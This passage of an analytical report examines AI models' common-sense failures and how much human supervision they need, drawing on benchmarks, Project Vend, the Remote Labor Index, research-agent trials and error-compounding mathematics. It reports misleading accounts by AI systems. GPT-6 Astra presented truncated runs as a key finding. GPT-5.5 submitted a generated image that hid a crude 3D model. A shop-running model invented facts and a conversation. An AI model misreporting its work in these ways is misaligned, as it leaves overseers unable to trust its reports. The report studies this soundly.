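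Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement does less damage because it changes the model less. With reinforcement, the model learns from its own attempts, while imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. They found that reinforcement shifted next-word probabilities much less than imitation did, and mainly for words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So". They also examined more than 20 models released by others, and most did not carry their gains in mathematics over to other areas. Those trained by reinforcement again did better, but the models also differ from one another in their data and starting points, so the experiment with Qwen is better evidence of the cause.

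*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds strong transfer between mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that included almost no programming raised a model's score on the coding test HumanEval by 24.4 points, from 58.5%. Training on ordinary chat requests raised it by 23.8 points. One plausible explanation for such similar gains from different material is that the model could already solve many of the test problems some of the time, and the training made it more reliable. If so, the same training might help with everyday questions that a model sometimes gets right, but would help less with those it always gets wrong.

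### When more reasoning does harm

Training a model to reason for longer can also introduce errors. Gema and colleagues told models, for example, that they had an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. The researchers inserted up to five irrelevant statements, such as a probability or a piece of code, between this information and the question.

When given irrelevant statements about mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest of its five responses to 30% in the longest. R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so it may have reasoned longer because it was already confused. The result for Claude Opus 4 is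 stronger because its accuracy fell whether or not the researchers set the amount.

Irrelevant remarks about philosophy, psychology or AI lowered accuracy by about two points at most. This fits earlier findings that irrelevant numbers do more harm than irrelevant descriptions. But when the researchers made the fruit question look like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more irrelevant statements, probably because the statements made the paradox harder to recognize. Older models had similar trouble with altered riddles.

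These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle such questions better. Still, the results show that reasoning doesn't reliably fix mistakes caused by surface cues, because longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to use irrelevant information. On BrainBench, too, extended thinking helped overall but coincided with lower scores on some traps.

### Training on the weakness itself

Developers can also collect many examples of one weakness and train models on them. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) did this for orientation in images. Their benchmark, DORI, has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about which way objects face, how far they have turned between two pictures, whether they face each other, and whether a picture is the right way up. Each type of question has a coarse version, such as whether a car faces the camera, and a fine one, such as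 the car's angle.

None of the 24 models that Tasnim and colleagues tested averaged more than 54.2% on the coarse questions or 45.0% on the fine ones. Fourteen people answered a sample of the questions, with only three options each, and got up to 92% right, about 20 points more than the best commercial model. Seeing whether a car faces the camera takes no special training, though the researchers describe these people as experts.

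The researchers then trained a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 27,000 of the questions. Its scores on 7,000 others rose by 37 to 43 points. Those questions came from the same collection, so tests by other researchers are better evidence of a general fix. The model improved on all eight outside tests, but by very different amounts:

- 26.7 points on whether objects are parallel, from 11.4% to 38.1%
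- 12.0 points on a broader spatial test called SAT, from 51.3% to 63.3%
- between 1.2 and 6.1 points on the other six.

Training gave gains of "up to 27%", as the paper states, but the median gain was about 3 points. The largest gain came on a test that closely resembles one of DORI's own tasks, comparing the directions that two objects face. The training therefore taught the model more than the listed questions, but most of what it learned helped little on less similar tests. Training a second copy of the model on the same number of unrelated image questions would show how much of the smaller gains came from general practice with image questions.

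Tasnim and colleagues single out one skill, judging whether a picture is the right way up, as unsolved under every intervention they tried. They conclude that solving it will require a change to how models are built or first trained. Their figures support this less clearly. On the coarse version of the task, training raised the Qwen model's score by 35 points, from 7.5% to 42.9%, which is still poor because guessing would give 34.8%. On the fine version, which asks how to restore the picture, the trained model scored 35.2%, more than twice the 16.0% expected from guessing.

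Training raised the model's score on the coarse version of the question about which way an object faces from 23.4% to 75.0%. On the fine version, the model scored 3.1% before training and 2.5% afterwards, far below the 19.8% expected from guessing. A model that can usually tell whether an object faces left or right should at least match guessing on the finer question. The low score may be due to the form of the model's answers or a fault in the scoring, and finding out would require reading the answers.

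Side effects, like those of Sidhu and Hockenmaier's training on grid directions, are another reason to check more than the trained skill.

### Programs that take over the human work

Many of DORI's images came with exact data about the position and rotation of each object, which the researchers' software turned into questions and answers. People had to label the orientation by hand in photographs without such data, but their main job was to decide what to ask and make sure that the questions were clear. Non-expert annotators pointed out confusing instructions, which the researchers then rewrote.

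Training can also use a scoring model instead of an answer key. In one experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*, a model trained on chat requests without reference answers, while a second model scored its responses. It got 79.2% on MATH500, about the same as the 79.8% of a model trained on mathematics problems with an answer check. The chat-trained model's reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers, so the gain came from better reasoning and not only from tidier answers.

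A scoring model may still miss a common-sense failure. It might score a fluent explanation of why walking 50 metres is healthy higher than a correct answer, especially if it relies on the same surface cue as the model it is grading. Written grading criteria can help, but someone has to write them correctly. Grading by a model saves people from reading every answer, but a mistake in the criteria can affect every grade, as it did when GPT-5.4 graded answers to Li's scenarios.

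Some everyday questions have definite answers, so they don't need a scoring model. A program can work out which side of an island the sea is on, and "drive" is a checkable answer to the car wash question. Developers could therefore use such questions for reinforcement learning, as they use mathematics problems. The training would also have to include versions in which the obvious answer is right, such as the trip for a gift card.

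A developer could use paired scenarios like Li's to test whether such training gives a general fix. The developer would train a model on every type of hidden requirement except one, such as the need for something to be present at the destination, and then test it on that type. If the model improved on both versions of these unfamiliar scenarios, it would have learned something that applies beyond the listed errors. Lay people could write the scenarios, since most adults know the answers.

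## How often people must still step in when models work

Test questions show which errors a model makes, but work can also go wrong because the model lacks expert knowledge, loses track of something it read earlier or has no suitable tool. To measure how much supervision common-sense failures require, a study has to separate them from these other causes, and few studies of models at work do so.

### A shop run by Claude

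For an experiment called Project Vend in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic, the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat program. It could also search the web, keep notes and ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shop.

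The model was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous items, but it lost money. The table lists some of its errors and others from a second phase later that year. The last column applies this report's definition of a common-sense failure, since Anthropic didn't sort the errors this way.

| What the model did | Phase | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online | First | Common sense |
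| Charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff got it free | First | Common sense |
| Gave Anthropic staff, nearly all of its customers, a 25% discount | First | Common sense |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | First | Invented fact |
| Sold metal cubes for less than they had cost | First | Price not checked |
| Wanted to message shoplifters whom nobody had identified | Second | Common sense |
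| Announced an employee as chief executive after an unsupported claim about a vote | Second | Common sense |
| Was ready to sign a contract for onions that US law bans | Second | Expertise |

Even these labels simplify the causes. When an employee questioned the staff discount, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could follow the argument, much as Sonnet 4.5 could explain why the car had to be at the car wash. Memory may be part of the reason it resumed them, because the shop's full history was too long to process at once and the model had to rely on notes. Anthropic also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it give in to customers too easily.

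The model also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and later told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. This episode fits none of the categories above well, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. For this phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the model a web browser, customer records and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was requiring the model to research prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

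The model, its tools and its instructions all changed, so the improvement doesn't show what a newer model would have achieved alone. The drop in below-cost sales is probably due in large part to the new stock list, because the model no longer had to look up or remember the purchase price.

Anthropic also tried using an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, to supervise the shopkeeper. This manager reduced discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Neither objected to the onion contract until an employee told them about a 1958 law against such deals.

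People still had to deliver goods, approve purchases and step in when customers had talked the model into something it shouldn't do. Many of those customers were Anthropic employees trying to trick it, so the experiment can't show how often people would have to step in at an ordinary shop. With customers who acted in good faith, the model had become much better at finding items and setting reasonable prices.

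### Finished work judged by experts

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a sales forecast. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, and experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in the year before the test came out in autumn 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 soon matched the experts, but the effects on the economy remained small.

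One reason may be that GDPval gives the model everything it needs. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that tasks this self-contained can't show that a model could take over a whole job. Transformer also reports that models seemed to do less well in occupations where a worker has to infer what a client wants. Common-sense failures like the car wash one depend on an unstated requirement, so a test with clearly stated requirements will miss many of them.

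High scores may also depend partly on models' familiarity with similar tasks. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, extended GDPval with new tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original tasks and 62.9% on the extended test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%, which reversed their order. If the new tasks were equally harder for every model, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts and the order should have stayed the same. Developers may have trained some models on tasks that resemble the originals, although the new tasks could also require different skills. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate.

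OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) also reports OpenAI's result on a test of finding and combining numbers from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so anyone using it for this work would still need to check the results.

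Models do far worse when they have to complete a freelancer's entire project. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's, and the majority decides.

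At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (6 projects). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, GPT-5.5 6.25%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.33% and Claude Fable 5 15.8% (38 projects).

Newer models account for only part of the increase. The original evaluation allowed $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and worked on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticized each piece of work so that the first could revise it. Running an older model with the same help would show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

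Scale Labs also recorded why evaluators rejected work from the earlier agents:

- 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings.
- 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too early.
- 17.6% had technical problems, such as empty or corrupt files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, for example because a house changed its design between two views.

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some projects must have failed for more than one reason. Scale Labs didn't have a separate category for common sense. Lay people could reject much of this work, since it takes no training to see that a file is empty or that a house has changed between images, but they couldn't necessarily repair it. The agent, however, may have made these errors because it had no good way to open the file or compare the images.

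As the work improves, more of its faults may be visible only to specialists. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looks much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone are crude when examined closely. The ring is only an example, because Scale Labs has not published the same breakdown of reasons for Fable 5.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the average covers only work that is still hard for models.

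The newest models haven't yet met this standard either. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and all of them fell short.

GPT-6 Astra made an error for Epoch AI that looks simple once someone points it out. While testing other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone can see that runs cut short are poor evidence of a model's ability, but it takes some experience with such tests to check the token limit. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* claimed in November 2026 that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of much of their work, but this example counts against it.

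### People and research agents

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) covers the work that OpenAI's research staff gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The figure doesn't show why researchers intervened. A researcher might have corrected an elementary mistake, supplied expert advice or had a new idea. It also doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded without help. Sorting a sample of the interventions by cause would show how much of this supervision is due to common-sense failures.

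OpenAI's researchers probably can't follow everything their agents do. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people leave nearly all the decisions to an agent. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

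The agents did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

A non-expert could have noticed some of the failures. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the broken rules to the agents losing track of their instructions as the work went on, so these failures are better described as failures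 of memory than of common sense.

A more serious error was in the reasoning. After several attempts to build a detector had failed, one agent argued that no such detector was possible. Most adults would see that a few failed attempts don't prove something impossible, but it takes an expert to find that argument in a technical paper in which even the expert reviewer struggled to tell what was important.

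Other AI programs had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents responded mainly by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Detecting the problem wasn't enough, as with the impossible tasks that Wu and colleagues set.

Kirgis and colleagues see a connection between models' trouble changing a research plan that isn't working and their mistakes on trick questions like those in SimpleBench, since models often fail to question the premise of a request. They didn't test whether models that do better on trick questions also do better at changing such plans.

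Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A second attempt at one paper, using GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, had most of the same problems. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

### Time horizons as a measure of reliability

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes reliability by the length of task a model can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five.

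To estimate these horizons, METR runs each model about eight times on each software task and fits a curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs and h is the 50% horizon. The constant b, which comes from the data, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of

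h × (1/4)^(1/b).

If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 90% horizon of less than two hours. Someone who needs reliable work therefore can't plan with the 16-hour figure.

Like accuracy, the horizon doesn't show whether a model always fails the same tasks. A model that does is much easier to supervise, because its user can learn which tasks to check.

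*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most estimates stayed within the earlier margins of error. But METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they no longer measure the strongest models well. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, it fails too few to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

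A long time horizon on software tasks also doesn't mean that a model can do every shorter task. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success didn't fall as tasks took professionals longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The car wash question takes an adult only seconds, and you couldn't tell from a model's time horizon that it might fail it.

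### How reliable are the people who check?

Human supervision helps only if people notice the errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees of experts reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and another committee would have rejected about half of those accepted.

These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted a quarter at random would disagree on

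2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

of them. The experts did better than that, but one expert verdict on open-ended work is still weak evidence. The experiments measured disagreement about quality, so they don't show how often reviewers missed a definite mistake.

The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index seem more reliable at first, since Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement. But nearly all the early projects failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% at random would agree on

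0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

of the projects. High agreement is therefore to be expected even if evaluators can't agree on which of the few good projects to accept. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, agreement by chance would be only about 73%, so a new measurement would be more informative.

An AI judge accepted far more work on the same projects than people did. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress but not decide whether to accept a particular piece of work.

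GPT-5.5's redesign of a bathroom shows how work that looks competent can mislead a checker. The brief asked for realistic pictures of the new design. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one, but had made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The difference is obvious to anyone who opens the 3D model, but a client who looked only at the picture could easily approve the work. Checking this work therefore takes knowledge, the right software and the time to use it.

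Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports a survey by BetterUp and Stanford researchers in which 40% of 1,150 US workers had received low-quality AI work in the previous month, which they or a colleague then had to redo. Surveys of workers like this one count only the bad work that someone recognized, so they can't show how many errors get through unnoticed.

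These studies of models at work can show that people still step in often, but not how often they fail to step in when they should. A direct test, which none of the studies ran, would put known errors into otherwise competent AI work and count how many of the errors people find. The errors should include simple ones, such as a fall reported as a rise, and ones that need expert knowledge to spot. Comparing experts with lay people, and careful checks with hurried ones, would show who should do the checking and how long it takes.

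## The arguments about rare cases and permanent supervision

People still step in often when models work, but that alone doesn't show that they always will have to. The argument for permanent supervision has four steps:

1. The remaining errors lie in the long tail of rare situations.
2. A model often can't tell that it is in such a situation.
3. No automatic check exists there.
4. So informed people have to keep checking the work.

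The best-known critics of language models make only parts of this argument. Gary Marcus argues for the first step. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that errors accumulate in long answers. Both blame the way current models work and want a different kind of AI, so their arguments support supervision only until someone builds it. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports Marcus's view that language models are useful mainly as a foundation for a later technology.

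### Are the remaining errors rare cases?

Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that generative AI fails on cases far enough from its training examples. He adds in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* that more complicated domains tend to have more of these unexpected cases. The altered riddles and the car wash question fit this account. Short trips and dirty cars are common in text, but a question that puts the two in conflict was new.

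The main objection is that models also succeed on new cases. In an exchange reported by The Decoder, LeCun's opponent, Brown, pointed to Mathematical Olympiad problems that models had solved without seeing them in training. Marcus could reply that those problems still resemble familiar ones. But if we judge how close a case is to the training data by whether the model succeeded, no result could contradict the claim. For a fair test, researchers would first choose a measure of distance, such as how similar a question is to the closest training text, and then check whether errors increase with distance. Outsiders could do this only for models with public training data.

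### A worked illustration of the long tail

Even if the remaining errors are rare cases, the effect of fixing them depends on how quickly the cases become rarer. The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. Rank all kinds of situation from the most to the least common, and suppose that the k-th kind has a frequency proportional to k⁻ᵃ, with a greater than 1. Developers fix the K most common kinds, and the model fails all the others. The remaining error is then roughly proportional to

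K¹⁻ᵃ.

Making ten times as many fixes therefore multiplies the error by 10¹⁻ᵃ. That cuts the error by 90% if a = 2, but by only about 20% if a = 1.1. The percentages in the table assume an unlimited number of kinds.

| | a = 2 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error after 1,000 fixes | 0.06% | 47% |
| Error after 10,000 fixes | 0.006% | 38% |
| Fixes needed to halve the error | 2 times as many | About 1,000 times as many |

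If a is close to 1, developers can fix every example that critics publish, and critics can still find new ones almost as easily as before. Marcus and Davis would then be right that new examples keep appearing, and Scott Alexander would be right that the old ones disappear.

The result is different for general fixes, which remove common and rare kinds of error alike. Suppose that one change in training removes 20% of all remaining errors. At a = 1.1, this reduces the error about as much as making ten times as many targeted fixes. Eleven such changes cut the error more than tenfold, whatever the value of a. At a = 1.1, a tenfold cut from targeted fixes alone would take ten billion times as many of them.

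A fix that spreads only to similar cases helps much less. If each fix covered 100 kinds instead of one, developers would have dealt with the 100K most common kinds, and the error at a = 1.1 would fall by only 37%. The small Llama model trained on the Alice puzzle received this narrow type of fix.

Nobody seems to have measured the value of a for common-sense questions. It would also depend on what counts as one kind, for example whether driving to a car wash and driving to have new tyres fitted belong together. Claude Fable 5 made 23% fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleBench, close to the 20% in the illustration. But an average over 213 trick questions can't show whether performance improved as much in rare situations as in common ones.

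### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls progress in reliability a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy says that each nine takes the same amount of work, and recalls that Tesla gained perhaps two or three in those five years. A demonstration that works nine times out of ten can therefore look nearly finished when most of the work remains.

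Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is more hopeful than the long-tail model with targeted fixes. Under his rule, equal amounts of work remove equal proportions of the remaining error, as a series of general fixes would. With targeted fixes, each further nine would need ten times as many fixes in total if a = 2, and ten billion times as many if a = 1.1. The rule is an impression from a few projects, so it isn't enough to establish which of these patterns applies to language models.

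Language models may also have an advantage over early self-driving cars, whose developers had to build basic perception before they could deal with unusual cases. A model put to a new use already has broad knowledge. Karpathy doubts how much this helps, because models still have many gaps.

The cars also show that supervision can continue out of sight. Karpathy says remote staff support cars with nobody at the wheel, but he says he does not know how closely they are involved. A passenger who sees an empty driver's seat could wrongly conclude that nobody is supervising.

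### Facts that appear once

If a model could flag the cases where it was likely to be wrong, people would have to check only those. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where DeepSeek-V3 didn't do this. The researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

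They prove that some errors of this type are unavoidable in a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data. If 20% of a billion examples are facts that appear once, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. The error rate is then at least 19%, minus δ.

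The share of facts seen once matters because it can be used to estimate how often the next question will be about a fact that never appeared. This method goes back to Alan Turing. A model cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning if it has never seen the date. A model that imitates text closely will still give a date where the text normally would, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

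A program that answers from a list of known facts and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. Its answers don't follow the probabilities in the training text, so δ is large and the theorem does not guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better if it guesses.

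"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

### Does the result reach common sense?

The theorem doesn't apply to questions like the one about the car wash, because anyone can work out that a car has to be where people wash it, whereas a birthday is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues treat such errors separately. They attribute mistakes in counting letters to a model poorly suited to the task, and note that DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably where DeepSeek-V3 failed. They attribute other errors to questions unlike the training data, such as a riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound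 of lead. A better model can remove both types of error.

*Innovation* (2026) points out another limit, this one in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which the theorem extends. In that framework, a fact is whatever can occur in the source documents. A true statement that never occurs in them would count as a hallucination, so the framework can't describe a model that correctly works out something new. The 2025 paper allows any definition of an error, but its theorem about facts seen once covers only arbitrary facts. The theorem comes closest to covering the reversal curse, because the name of an obscure person's son is also arbitrary.

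Abstaining is also less useful for common-sense failures. Most models in Opper's test chose "walk" every time, so asking again would not have revealed any uncertainty. Answering "I don't know" would have avoided the error, but most users would still expect a better answer.

Some evidence suggests that models have more information about their errors than they express. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. They also cite research that uses a model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer is right. It is unknown whether such signals would have given a warning on the car wash question. The second step of the argument is therefore stronger as a description of how chatbots answer than as a claim about what models could learn to report.

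### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step is right with probability p independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, a model completes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

LeCun applies the same arithmetic to every token of an answer. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun argues, in posts copied on the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, so models would have to stop producing text one token at a time. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun still held this view in September 2025.

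The same formula can support a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length at which success falls to one half as

ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on single steps therefore makes tasks ten times as long possible.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Recovery makes the largest difference. If a model catches and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success becomes

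(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If 1% of steps go wrong and nine out of ten errors are repaired, the chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if only 0.1% of steps went wrong.

A model's chance of success need not keep falling as tasks get longer if it can go back and correct earlier errors. Suppose it goes off course in 1% of steps and, once off course, gets back in 10% of steps. Over many steps, the chance that it is on course levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. This calculation applies to a draft the model can revise, but not to a payment it has already sent. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems match this calculation or LeCun's more closely, but reports no results.

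Models don't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three models. GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its own errors. The strongest model, which was right 94% of the time, corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the few errors it made were harder to fix. If a model corrected 16.7% of its errors in the 100-step example, its success rate would rise only from 37% to 43%. GPT-3.5 is old, so these rates are a poor guide to current reasoning models.

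Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this part of the test, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models didn't. GPT-5 with reasoning managed over 2,100 steps in one reply. At a constant error rate, that would mean about one error in 3,000 steps.

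Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that errors do lasting damage only at a small share of tokens, such as those that state a fact or commit the answer to a conclusion. If each of the 1,000 tokens in an answer had a 1% chance of such an error, almost no answers would be correct, but if only ten tokens carried that risk, about 90% would be. Arbuzov and colleagues base their argument on other people's studies and haven't fitted their formula to data.

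### When in a long task do errors occur?

Supervisors could save time if they knew when a model is most likely to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results were explained well by a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, which persuaded Ord that the rate falls during a task (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead reports that the failure rate accelerates.

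Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has no chance of failing on half of its tasks, and a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the others. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. Each extra hour reduces the completion rate by a smaller proportion, although the failure rate is constant within every task.

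Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao finds signs of a rising failure rate in METR's repeated runs of five leading models from an older data set, but the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests could produce the same pattern. For now, these studies don't show whether people should concentrate on the beginning or the end of an agent's work.

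Estimates are least certain at the level of reliability that supervisors care about most. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but for tasks that models complete 99% of the time, one curve gives a length 20 times the other.

### Checks that need no people

Some long tasks already have good automatic checks. The program Lean can verify each step of a formal proof, for example. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead. Their system solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves, and made no errors. Each call to a model dealt with a single move, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

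pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99% and the required lead is four votes, the system would get about one move in 100 million wrong, so it would complete a million moves without error 99% of the time.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model is right 20% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate to 1.5%. Arbuzov and colleagues also distinguish errors that vary from one attempt to the next from errors that every attempt repeats, but they have no way to tell in advance which type a question will produce.

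Using several different models doesn't necessarily help. In the first run of Opper's test, a vote among all 53 models would have gone 42 to 11 for walking, the wrong answer. Voting can remove many accidental errors, but it can also reinforce errors that models make because they respond to the same surface cue.

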